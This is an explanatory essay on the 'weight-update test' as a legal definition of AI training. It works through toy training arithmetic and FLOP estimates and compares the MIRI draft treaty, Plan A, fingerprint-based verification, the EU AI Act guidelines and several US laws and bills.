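# Weight Updates as the Legal Test of an AI Training Run

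## How AI models are trained and run, and why agreements separate the two

The weight-update test is a candidate rule under which a computing workload counts as training an AI model if and only if it changes the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. Some proposals for international agreements on AI would limit the training of new models but let people keep using existing ones. Training and use happen on the same chips, often in the same building, so such an agreement needs a definition that distinguishes the two.

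### Training, one weight at a time

A current AI model is a very long calculation, most of it multiplication and addition. The computer converts the input into a list of numbers, multiplies them by the model's weights, and adds up the results. It repeats this through many layers, and the last layer produces the output. Engineers call one run through the layers a forward pass. In a large language model, the kind used in chatbots, the input is text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the output is a probability for each token that might come next.

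A model with a single weight is enough to show how training works. Suppose the model multiplies its input by a weight w, which currently stands at 2, and the training data contain an input of 3 whose correct answer is 9. The ideal weight would be 3. One round of training then has four steps:

1. The forward pass gives the model's output: 2 × 3 = 6.
2. The loss measures how wrong that output is. A common choice is the squared error, here (6 − 9)² = 9.
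3. The backward pass works out how the loss would respond to a small change in the weight. For the squared error, calculus gives 2 × (6 − 9) × 3 = −18. This number is the gradient, and its minus sign means that a larger w would bring a smaller loss.
4. The optimizer step changes the weight. The simplest optimizer multiplies the gradient by a small constant, the learning rate, and subtracts the result. With a learning rate of 0.01, w becomes 2 − 0.01 × (−18) = 2.18.

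With w at 2.18, the model outputs 6.54, and the loss falls from 9 to about 6.05. Real training repeats this cycle over enormous amounts of data and adjusts billions of weights at once. Under the weight-update test, the cycle counts as training only because step 4 changes w. A workload that stopped after step 3 would compute a gradient but leave w at 2, so it would not be training under the test.

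Most optimizers also carry information over from one round to the next. One common type keeps 90 percent of its previous running total and adds the new gradient to it. In a second round on the same example, the gradient is −14.76, the running total becomes 0.9 × (−18) − 14.76 = −30.96, and w moves to about 2.49, compared with 2.33 under the simple optimizer. The running total is an example of optimizer state, which a developer needs to resume training where it stopped but not to run the finished model. Adam, a widely used optimizer, keeps two such numbers for every weight, so the optimizer state can take up more memory than the model. During training, developers regularly save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, usually together with the optimizer state. Checkpoints let them recover from a crash or go back to an earlier version.

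### Running a finished model

Inference means running a model to produce outputs, and it needs only the forward pass. Given an input of 4, the toy model returns 2.18 × 4 = 8.72, and w stays at 2.18. Weights that do not change during a workload are called frozen.

Other things do change during inference. A language model produces text one token at a time, and the calculation for each new token draws on all the tokens before it. For every token, each layer of the model computes two sets of numbers called keys and values. The keys determine how relevant an earlier token is to the current one, and the values hold what that token contributes. The system stores both in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them at each step. The cache grows with every token, and the system normally deletes it some time after the request ends.

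The cache can be large. A model with 80 layers that caches 2,048 numbers per layer for each token stores about 164,000 numbers per token, or 1.6 billion for a 10,000-token document. All of these numbers influence what the model produces next. But they are stored state, which is what a system keeps between steps or requests apart from its weights, so filling the cache is inference under the weight-update test.

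### Counting the computation

The usual unit for the size of a training run is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. As a rule of thumb, inference takes about 2 FLOP per weight per token, because each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition. Training includes this forward pass and adds a backward pass, which takes about 4 FLOP per weight per token. One multiplication and addition calculate how the weight should change, and another pair carries the error signal back to the previous layer. Training therefore takes about 6 FLOP per weight per token. This estimate leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the text. For models that use only a fraction of their weights for each token, only the active weights count.

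Training a model with 8 billion weights on 1 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (8 × 10^9) × 10^12 = 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP. Using that model to answer a question takes about 2 × (8 × 10^9) × 1,000 = 1.6 × 10^13 FLOP if the question and answer total 1,000 tokens. Three billion such answers take as much computation as the training run, and a service with 100 million users who each ask ten questions a day would reach that total in three days. The amount of computation a data center performs is therefore not enough to tell whether anyone there is training a model, and a limit in FLOP works only once someone has decided which FLOP to count.

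Developers train models in several ways. Pre-training starts with random weights and adjusts them to fit a huge body of text or other data; a language model, for example, is trained to predict the next token. Fine-tuning continues training an existing model on a smaller, more specialized set of examples. Reinforcement learning has the model produce outputs, scores them, and changes the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Post-training refers to fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on a pre-trained model.

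Reinforcement learning already includes some inference, since the model has to generate outputs before anyone can score them. If every generated token then goes through one round of training, generation accounts for 2 of every 8 FLOP, so a quarter of the run's arithmetic is, taken by itself, ordinary inference.

### The MIRI draft: limits on the size of training runs

In November 2025 the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit concerned with extinction risk from AI, published a draft treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. Its purpose would be to hold off artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people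 can build it safely. They think that could take decades. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft gives the main numbers:

| Activity | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Training run up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Training run above 10^22 FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Any training above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Chip clusters larger than 16 H100-equivalents | Only in monitored facilities |
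| Use of current AI models | Continues |

For a monitored run, the developer would give its code, its data and a FLOP estimate to a new international inspectorate, the Coalition Technical Body. Both American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve the run. The inspectorate could ask for data on the model at particular checkpoints and pause the run if it found the results alarming. It could also authorize some specialized training, such as for narrow medical purposes.

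The separate limit on post-training matters because strong models already exist. Without that limit, a developer could take a model that predates the agreement and add almost 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning.

An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, an AI chip made by the American company NVIDIA. MIRI estimates that 16 of them cost very roughly $500,000 as of 2025 and compares such a cluster to one at a well-funded university lab. An H100 can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second at the 16-bit precision common in training, and a well-run job might achieve 40 percent of that. At that rate, 16 H100s would pass 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days but would need about five years to reach 10^24. A cluster just small enough to be allowed outside monitored facilities could therefore cross the lower threshold fairly easily but could not practically reach the prohibited scale.

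Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous capabilities, so they set the limits low. By their figures, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. Both exceed the prohibited threshold. People could presumably keep running either model under the draft agreement, which preserves access to current, safe AI applications, but nobody could lawfully train it again from scratch. Whether work on these models is legal therefore depends on whether it counts as training.

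A fixed limit also becomes less effective over time, because better algorithms and data let developers get more capability from the same number of FLOP. The draft therefore also restricts some research, including work on training methods that would greatly raise capabilities or cut the computation they require. The Coalition Technical Body could update most definitions unless the coalition's Executive Council, initially the United States and China, vetoed the change, so an outdated definition of training could probably be fixed without a formal amendment.

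Under the draft, inspectors would have to classify workloads, because a monitored facility must close if they cannot confirm that its chips are doing no prohibited training or research. Scher and colleagues say that monitoring chips begins with finding out whether they are running existing AI models or training new ones. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the proposal, Scher acknowledged that telling benign AI activities from dangerous ones is a challenge.

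Opinions differ on how soon inspectors could do this. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the allocation of computing resources to training and inference among the things that can be verified "today or in the near future". The blogger David (in Somerville), who surveyed the current technical work but disclaims any expertise, is more cautious in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026). He writes that the tools are not ready to deploy, so a treaty pausing training today would probably mean shutting data centers down until working tools allowed them to restart. If he is right, people could keep using existing models during a pause on new ones only if inspectors could tell training from inference.

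### Plan A: a temporary halt to new training

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a scenario called *AI 2040*. The group describes the scenario's policy, Plan A, as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. Countries declare their computing infrastructure, and the world temporarily stops all new training runs while negotiators work out permanent rules, but existing models keep running.

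In the scenario, companies resume training new models in the early 2030s, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author contributed some of the scenario's text. The training takes place inside monitored data centers, under a ceiling on capabilities that both countries raise at the same time and rate.

Semafor described the opening phase as a temporary pause of frontier AI research, which is broader than a halt to training runs. The legal difference would be serious, because much AI research involves no training. A ban on training runs would still allow researchers to test finished models, for example, or design better ways to use them.

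Plan A uses inference-only verification during the halt and allows verified training in the later phase. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, uses "inference-only verification" to mean methods of establishing that monitored chips do nothing except inference from permitted models. Training verification checks that training stays within agreed restrictions, such as a cap on FLOP. Lui writes that it is arguably harder technically but allows some training to continue.

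A complete halt and the MIRI draft also require different things of a definition. Read literally, a complete halt prohibits even one small training workload, so an overinclusive definition would prohibit activities at every scale that the halt was never meant to stop. Overinclusion matters less under the MIRI draft. Fine-tuning a model of 70 billion weights on 100 million tokens takes about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the monitored threshold, so it hardly matters whether the definition covers it. But the draft, unlike a halt, requires someone to decide where a training run begins and ends, and which computation belongs to it, before the total can be compared with 10^22 or 10^24 FLOP.

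Both documents are proposals, and no treaty of this kind is in force. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written on December 1, 2026, Plan A co-author Lifland (2026) described an international deal as something still to be negotiated and named both Plan A and the MIRI draft as possible models. He was answering Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who had written the day before that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable".

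## The weight-update test, word by word

The weight-update test compares a model's weights before and after a workload. The workload begins with weights W, stored state S and an input x. It returns an output y and leaves behind weights W′ and stored state S′:

(W, S, x) → (y, W′, S′)

The workload is training if and only if W′ differs from W. A change from S to S′ does not affect the classification.

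In the toy model, moving w from 2 to 2.18 changed W, so it was training. Filling a chatbot's KV cache changes only S, so it is inference.

These verdicts are easy only because someone has already decided which numbers belong to W and which to S, and the arithmetic does not determine that choice. Suppose the toy model also adds a stored number s to its result, so that y = w × x + s, with w at 2.18 and s at 0. For an input of 3 it returns 6.54, but the correct answer is 9. An engineer can correct this by raising w to 3 or by setting s to 2.46. Changing w is training in either case, but changing s is training only if the agreement puts s in W.

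If an agreement put every number in W, including caches, every chat would count as training, but if it put very few there, developers could change most of a model's behavior without the change counting as training. The rule for sorting the numbers therefore largely determines what the agreement covers, and that rule is implicit in four ordinary words, "workload", "updates", "model" and "weights".

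### Four words

The definition of "workload" determines the two moments at which an inspector compares the weights. In reinforcement learning, an hour of generating outputs is inference if that hour is the workload, but training computation if the workload is the whole run. If a run totals 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP and a quarter of that is generation, excluding generation lowers the total to 0.9 × 10^22, below the MIRI draft's threshold for monitoring. If a system changes its weights during a task and restores them at the end, comparing them only at the start and finish would show no change.

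"Updates", read literally, covers any difference, even in the last digit of one weight, so a memory fault that flips a single bit would count as training. A round of training can also fail to count. If w is already 3, the gradient is 2 × (9 − 9) × 3 = 0, and the simple optimizer leaves w unchanged. This matters little, because a real run on billions of weights will practically never end exactly where it began. Replacement matters more, because a server that unloads one model and loads another holds different numbers afterwards, though nobody has trained anything. The test therefore has to compare two states of the same model, which requires a definition of "the same model".

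To define "model", *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) screened 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. It found the boundary between a model and the system around it unclear, and proposed its own. It defines a model as trained parameters and the architecture that specifies how to compute with them. A system adds an interface and whatever else connects the model to the world. In a chatbot, the weights are part of the model. Prompts, the temperature setting (which controls how randomly the system picks the next token), any database the system searches, and activations (the intermediate results of a forward pass) are outside it. Trained parts count as one model if they produce a single result together and are of no use separately.

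The hardest case for Sun and colleagues is a filter that screens a chatbot's inputs or outputs. Some filters are lists of rules, while others are small trained models, and Sun and colleagues answer only "maybe" on whether a filter with weights is part of the chatbot's model. If a company retrains such a filter and leaves the chatbot frozen, it has updated a model, but it has updated the model that an agreement restricts only if the drafters defined that model to include the filter.

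The word "weights" could make the definition circular. If an agreement used the phrase "trained parameters" to define weights and then applied the weight-update test, training would mean changing the numbers that training produces. Sun and colleagues list avoiding circularity among the requirements for a legal definition. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose wording many AI laws follow, instead describes parameters as changing while developers build the model and says they "usually remain fixed after deployment". This criterion is awkward here because it identifies weights partly by their staying the same, which is what the test is meant to check. Under it, a number would look less like a weight the more often a system changed it during use.

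A drafter could avoid the circular definition by defining W as the contents of a file that the developer registers on a set date, instead of describing the numbers. A new model has no such file yet, so the agreement would still need a description for it.

### The MIRI clause

The MIRI draft's definition is close to the bare weight-update test, but not the same. In Article II, Scher and colleagues define a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters" using "gradient-based or other search/learning methods". Their examples include pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and large-scale hyperparameter searches "that update parameters". Hyperparameters are settings, such as the learning rate, that developers choose before training begins. A draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* contains the identical clause.

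"Optimizes" is narrower than "updates". It implies that the process makes the parameters better by some measure, whereas the bare rule does not mention purpose. Suppose an engineer rounds w from 2.18 to 2.2 to save space. This is training under the bare rule but arguably not under the MIRI clause, because the engineer wanted a smaller file and accepted slightly worse weights to get it. A flipped bit is not optimization either. The clause therefore avoids some silly results, but inspectors must now decide whether a process was optimizing anything. They could look in the code for a score that the process is designed to improve, so they would not necessarily have to determine what the developer intended.

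It is less clear whether optimization has to succeed. Suppose a program tries a thousand variations on a model's weights, finds none better, and keeps the original. W′ equals W, so the search is not training under the bare rule. It may well be training under the MIRI clause, since searching for better parameters is a natural meaning of "optimizes".

The phrase about methods barely narrows the clause. A developer who changed weights at random and kept the changes that raised a test score would use no gradients but would plainly be conducting a search. "Learning methods" is also almost as hard to define as "training".

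The broadest part of the clause describes parameters as "specifications of the propagation of information through a neural network". It names weights and biases (numbers that a layer adds to its results, like s in the toy model if it is learned) only as examples. A determined lawyer could argue that the keys in a KV cache, which set the relevance of earlier tokens, also specify how information propagates. Scher and colleagues surely did not intend to classify every conversation as a training run, but the wording does not rule it out. In the notation above, the clause does not fix the boundary between W and S.

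The draft excludes prompting only in its definition of "methods used to create frontier models", which bears on the restrictions on research. That definition covers architectures, optimizers, data curation and training algorithms, but leaves out "methods that do not change the parameters of a trained model", with prompting as the example. The definition of a training run has no such exclusion. A lawyer could argue that the omission is deliberate and that an automated search for the best prompt might count as training. The better reading is that the exclusion presupposes that prompting leaves parameters unchanged, and that "parameters" means the same thing in both definitions. Adding a sentence to the training-run definition that excludes prompting would settle the question.

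The word "AI" in the clause is also a problem, because its definition is broad enough that a spellchecker's parameters count as "an AI's parameters". Scher and colleagues concede in their notes that the definition may be too broad and needs refining to clearly exclude obviously safe systems such as spellcheck.

### The case for the test

The best argument for drawing the line at the weights is that developers now make models by changing their weights. Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning use different data and score outputs differently, but all of them produce new weights. The rule therefore doesn't need a list of techniques, and it would cover a new training algorithm without amendment, provided that the algorithm changed weights.

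The weight-update test also suits a halt on new models that lets people keep using existing ones. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many of these models have public weights, so Scher and colleagues think it is infeasible to stop people from using them but feasible to stop large modifications through post-training. The test can distinguish use from modification because fine-tuning a model changes its weights and running it does not.

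This argument depends on the existing models being safe enough to run. Scher and colleagues accept that if a model could already cause a catastrophe through inference, governments would have to control inference as well, by more invasive means. Even a perfect definition of training would not help much then.

The test also doesn't depend on intent. A government's reasons for running a workload are hard to prove, and the MIRI draft has to presume them in one place, where it treats unauthorized AI development that breaks its training limits as an attempt to create superintelligence. Under the weight-update test, a company that fine-tunes a model to be more polite and a company that fine-tunes it to do better AI research are both training it. The rule is blunt, but both companies can tell in advance whether it applies to them.

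The remaining advantage is that someone can check whether weights have changed without seeing them. A cryptographic hash function, such as SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a short string called a fingerprint. A model with 8 billion weights at two bytes each fills 16 gigabytes, but its SHA-256 fingerprint takes 32 bytes. Changing a single weight produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another file with the same fingerprint. A developer could register the fingerprint of W with an inspectorate and keep the weights secret. If a fingerprint taken later matches, the weights have not changed, so W′ = W.

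### Fingerprints and approved weights

A fingerprint can be trusted only as far as the hardware that computes it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe comparing hashes to confirm that a developer deploys the model that evaluators tested. They consider the problem mostly solved in principle, but doubt that existing AI chips are secure enough for use between rival states. One use for such a check, according to MIRI's summary of their work, is to catch a developer who submits a weaker model for evaluation.

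The same comparison could run on the chips themselves. Scher and Thiergart describe chips that occasionally record the part of the model held in their memory, as a short hash or in full, an idea they credit to a 2023 proposal by Shavit. They rate its feasibility as medium and expect it to take one to five years.

Inspectors might instead watch for the updates as they happen. Training rewrites the weights repeatedly, so a monitor could in theory look for changing values in a chip's memory. Scher and Thiergart rate this as medium too, with less than three years of development, but they list it among the "speculative" differences between training and inference and say they do not know how anyone would implement it or how reliable it would be. Without a design, the three-year figure is little more than a guess. They rate a rival approach, blocking the backward pass, as low and possibly impossible.

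Exact matching may also be stricter than an agreement needs. Companies often serve one model in several number formats, and each version has its own fingerprint, so developers would have to register them all. Scher and Thiergart suggest a less strict tool, a signed version history that could show whether one model derives from another with only a few changes. They expect routine efficiency improvements to be somewhat hard to fit into it.

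In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya points out that a fingerprint mismatch could come from a covert violation, a cosmic ray that flips a bit, or a mistake in the checking software. Cankaya wants the parties to agree beforehand on stages of disclosure and investigation that end in a finding of error or malice. The bare rule doesn't help separate these cases, because it would count the cosmic ray's bit flip as training.

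With a list of approved weights, inspectors would check whether the weights on a chip are on the list instead of establishing what happened to a model. Cankaya's sample rules for a future agreement would require developers to commit fingerprints of every checkpoint to at least one independent body and to deploy only approved AI systems, even internally. A system might have to pass a standard set of evaluations to be approved.

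In discussions of how to verify Plan A, the list includes inference code as well as weights. Inspectors would rerun a random sample of a data center's workloads and confirm that each used an approved program with approved weights. Scher and Thiergart describe a similar idea for chips, which would run only code that an international authority had certified for a particular model and server. They rate this as medium, at two to five years.

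A list of approved weights solves the replacement problem, because a server that swaps one approved model for another holds approved weights before and after the swap. It also rules out models that someone trained out of the inspectors' sight, because their weights would not be on the list. But it restricts what people may run, which a definition of training does not, and the approving body would have to review every harmless fine-tuned model that anyone wanted to use.

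*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes fingerprinting the data entering and leaving a data center instead of the weights. Devices would hash all of this data so that an auditor could later demand the originals. In the notation above, this mainly records x and y. An auditor would still need a rule for deciding whether the workload connecting them was training.

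### Standards for a legal definition

Most of these points reflect general requirements for legal definitions. In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, Schuett (2019) derived six such requirements from EU and US law and from good legislative practice. Schuett argued that the term "artificial intelligence" is too broad and vague to define a regulation's scope, and that lawmakers should consider technical approaches, applications and capabilities instead. The weight-update test is a definition by technical approach because it depends on how someone makes a model, regardless of the model's applications or capabilities.

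| Requirement | Meaning | Schuett's verdict on technical approaches |
|---|---|---|
| Not overinclusive | Leaves out cases that need no regulation | Fails |
| Not underinclusive | Covers all the cases that need regulation | Fails |
| Precise | Gives a clear answer in each case | Meets |
| Understandable | Needs no expert knowledge, at least in principle | Meets |
| Practicable | Takes little effort and uses information that is typically available | Meets |
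| Flexible | Can accommodate technical progress | Unknown |

Schuett calls these verdicts subjective, and they concern regulation within a country, but they carry over fairly well to the weight-update test. Schuett's example of overinclusion is a game-playing program built with reinforcement learning, which the weight-update test would also cover. Schuett's reason for the underinclusion verdict is that relevant risks do not come from any single technique. The weight-update test may be underinclusive because it would miss techniques that make a model more capable without changing W.

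The judgment about practicability carries over least well to rival governments. Schuett considers information about a system's technical approach easy to obtain, which is reasonable when a regulator can order a company to produce it. Rival governments cannot give each other such orders, and model weights would be among their closest secrets. Fingerprints would partly solve this problem, but Scher and Thiergart's estimates suggest that robust checks will take years to develop.

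Schuett notes that a broad definition of a technique lasts longer but is less precise, and the two versions of the test show the same trade-off. The bare rule, with W fixed as the contents of a registered file, gives a yes or no for every workload, but it would cover less if developers moved learning out of the weights and into some other store. The MIRI clause, with its wide notion of parameters, might still apply, but it would invite arguments about caches. Scher and colleagues drafted broadly because they feared that a ban on machine learning alone would encourage researchers to invent methods outside the definition. For much the same reason, Sun and colleagues recommend that legal definitions describe functions rather than methods, a recommendation that counts against any rule about weights.

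Schuett proposes to reduce overinclusion by combining several elements. A rule might apply only to facial recognition that is used for law enforcement and developed with a particular kind of training. The MIRI draft similarly adds size limits and exemptions for specialized training to its definition. But conditions joined by "and" can only narrow a rule, so an agreement needs a further rule, joined by "or", to cover activities that leave the weights unchanged. The draft's restrictions on research supply part of that rule, although the definition of frontier methods excludes prompting and everything else that does not change a trained model's parameters.

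## How existing laws define training and changes to a model

Lawmakers in the European Union and the United States have already had to define training. Most of their rules use the amount of training to determine which models' developers must test for dangers, report incidents or publish information, without limiting training itself. A vague definition does limited harm in such rules, because the worst result is usually a missing or unnecessary report. Under an agreement that prohibits training, whether a data center has to close could depend on how a vague definition is interpreted.

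### The EU counts computation meant to add capability

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, puts duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, meaning companies that develop models able to do many different tasks and put them on the European market. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have stricter duties. Under Article 51(2), a model is presumed to have systemic risk when "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

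The article does not specify which computation is used for training. Recital 111 provides guidance, but it is part of the Act's preamble, which helps courts interpret the law and imposes no duties. The recital includes computation for any activity meant to make the model more capable before its release, and gives pre-training, fine-tuning and synthetic data generation as examples.

Synthetic data are training examples written by an AI model, and writing them is inference. Suppose a developer has a model with 8 billion weights write 1 trillion tokens, keeps the best tenth, and trains the same model on them. Writing the tokens takes 2 × (8 × 10^9) × 10^12 = 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP. Training on the 100 billion tokens kept takes 6 × (8 × 10^9) × 10^11 = 4.8 × 10^21 FLOP. The weights are therefore frozen for more than three-quarters of the computation. Recital 111 includes all of this computation, but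 the weight-update test would include only the training, unless the agreement treated the whole project as one workload.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) are just as broad here. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the computation for all 100 counts, because the developer needed them all to find the 10. Providers should generally include everything that contributes to the model's capabilities, but the Commission lists several exceptions:

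| Computation | Counts toward 10^25 FLOP? | Updates the model's own weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, even if discarded | Yes | No |
| Generating synthetic data that anyone can access | No | No |
| Evaluating a model or probing it for dangerous behavior | No | No |
| Experiments that help only by teaching the researchers something | No | No, but they may train other models |
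| Training a separate model to score outputs in reinforcement learning | No | No, but it updates the scoring model |
| Training a parent model for the new model to imitate | No | No, but it updates the parent |

The activities in the last three rows can involve enormous numbers of weight updates. The Commission does not count them because it is estimating how capable one particular model is. They would matter under an agreement to halt training, however, because an experimental model or a parent model may be dangerous too.

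The guidelines also define training compute more narrowly for models without systemic risk, as "the total amount of compute directly contributing to parameter updates in the model". This is close to the weight-update test, but it measures a quantity and does not classify workloads. It is unclear what "directly" covers. The forward pass in a round of training surely qualifies, because the backward pass depends on its results. Generating outputs for reinforcement learning is one step further removed from the updates, and it could make up a quarter of the run's arithmetic.

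Computation is only the first test of whether the Act covers a model. The European Commission uses 10^23 FLOP as the usual minimum for a general-purpose model, which must also be able to generate language, or images or video from text. A chess program trained with 10^24 FLOP still falls outside the rules. So does a speech transcriber trained with that much computation, because it does only one job, even though it can generate text. These conditions avoid the overinclusion that Schuett illustrated with a game-playing program, but they depend on what the model can do.

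### The one-third rule

Companies often modify models that someone else made. The AI Act recognizes that fine-tuning can produce a new model, but it does not specify when the company doing the fine-tuning takes on a provider's duties. In the European Commission's view, the company takes on these duties only if its work significantly changes how general or capable the model is, or how much systemic risk it poses. The Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the modification used more than a third as much computation as training the original model.

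Take a model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training data. The original training took 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, so the threshold for a modification is 2.4 × 10^23. To exceed it by ordinary fine-tuning, a company would need more than 5 trillion tokens, a third of the original amount. The number of weights appears in both calculations and cancels out:

6 × weights × new tokens > ⅓ × 6 × weights × original tokens

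new tokens > ⅓ × original tokens

The Commission chose a relative threshold so that the rule would treat large and small models alike. A company that fine-tunes the example model on 100 million tokens uses 4.8 × 10^18 FLOP, one fifty-thousandth of the threshold. The company has trained the model under the weight-update test, but it has not become a provider under the Commission's rule.

Most companies stay below the threshold. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes cases above it as exceptional, and the law firm Weil's *Are you a GPAI model provider?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about forms of fine-tuning that use little compute. A company that does cross the threshold has to document only its own changes and new data, although a company that modifies a model with systemic risk also takes on the stricter duties.

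The rule has a fallback for companies that do not know the original total and cannot estimate it. They use a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 otherwise. This can make a large difference:

| Original model | Original training | Threshold if known | Threshold if unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP | 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP |
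| A model with systemic risk | 5 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |

A company that spends 10^23 FLOP modifying the first model is a provider only if it cannot find out or estimate how much computation the model's original training took. The new weights would be the same either way. Even when the threshold is known, it can be unclear whether a company has crossed it, because the European Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30 percent. If the company reports 2 × 10^23 FLOP, the real figure could be 2.6 × 10^23, which is above the threshold.

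The one-third rule applies only to outsiders. For the original provider, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, and all later development by that provider belongs to the same model. The law firm Clifford Chance notes in *Is the AI Act any clearer with respect to GPAI models?* that earlier working documents applied the one-third threshold to original providers too. Under the final version, an outsider and the original provider could make the same changes to the same weights with different legal results. When a customer fine-tunes a model through a developer's online service, it may be unclear which of them is the modifier. The Commission suggests looking at who controls the weights.

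This creates a gap near the 10^25 FLOP threshold. If the original provider uses 9 × 10^24 FLOP and an outsider adds 2 × 10^24, the total of 1.1 × 10^25 is enough for the presumption of systemic risk. But the outsider has used less than a third of the original compute, so by the indicative criterion it is not a provider and does not have to notify the Commission. If the original provider had done the same work before release, it would have had to notify the Commission within two weeks. The Commission could still designate the modified model as a systemic risk on other grounds, and it treats the one-third figure as indicative, which leaves room for case-by-case judgment.

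The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They matter in practice because the European Commission enforces these provisions and says it can impose fines from August 2, 2026.

### American definitions

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, required reports on any model "trained using a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26" operations. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) points out that the order left unclear whether fine-tuning counted. If a developer pre-trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and fine-tuned it with another 1.2 × 10^25, the total of 1.02 × 10^26 would exceed the threshold, but neither stage would alone.

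Pistillo and Villalobos proposed counting fine-tuning once it uses more than 15 percent of the original training computation. They chose this figure because fine-tuning that used 14.4 percent improved performance by about 2 percent, which was statistically significant. The fine-tuning in the example uses only 13 percent, so the model would still escape. Pistillo and Villalobos also plot three families of models, including one trained on mathematics, that were all fine-tuned with less than 10 percent of the original computation. They conclude that fine-tuning can significantly affect capabilities, particularly in narrow tasks. This is a reason to doubt any percentage threshold, including the EU's one-third rule, since a model needs only a narrow skill to be dangerous in, say, cyberattacks.

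In 2024, the Commerce Department proposed rules to carry out the order and tried to fill this gap. It defined a training run as any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power, including fine-tuning. This answers the question about the 1.2 × 10^25 operations, but "learns" is vague. A chatbot that picks up a pattern from examples in a user's message arguably learns from data, though its weights stay frozen. An engineer who averages the weights of two models changes weights without using any data. The rules were still proposals when President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025.

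Earlier that month, the Biden administration had issued a rule requiring licenses to export the weights of unpublished models trained with at least 10^26 operations. The amount of training computation determined which models the rule covered, but the rule restricted sending the finished weights abroad, which doesn't change them. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

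California's legislature was more specific about modifications. Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, fine-tuning a covered model would have produced another covered model if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. With less fine-tuning, the result would have been a "derivative", as would an unmodified copy or a copy combined with other software, neither of which involves any change to the weights. The drafters evidently wanted the law to apply to all versions of a model, whether or not anyone had trained it further.

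California's current law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations. It adds the computation for the original training run to that for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications" by the developer. The model with 1.02 × 10^26 operations would therefore be over the threshold. People could dispute whether changes that involve no training are "material," but many such changes take very little computation, so they would rarely affect the total.

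New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, used the same threshold and added a minimum computing cost of $100 million. It also covered models made by distillation, which means training one model to imitate another, if the original was a frontier model and the distillation cost more than $5 million. A small training run could therefore bring a model under the law if the developer trained it to imitate a frontier model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on amendments to bring it closer to California's law.

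S. 2938, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill reproduced by Congress.wiki, would treat anyone who "substantially modifies" a covered system as its developer. Its definition of "computing power" covers the resources for training, deploying and running models, so the term alone would not separate training from inference.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026, would go much further than reporting. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that it would also pause development of the most advanced systems until a new federal department had set safety rules. Its permanent ban depends on capability. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the ban covers systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range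 of tasks, and also systems that "can easily be modified" to do so, which means a developer could break the law before making the modification.

The bill would also prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of six "precursor" traits, according to Reason's critical commentary *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). The first trait is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. Because the ban covers possession, it would apply to such a system even if its weights were frozen.

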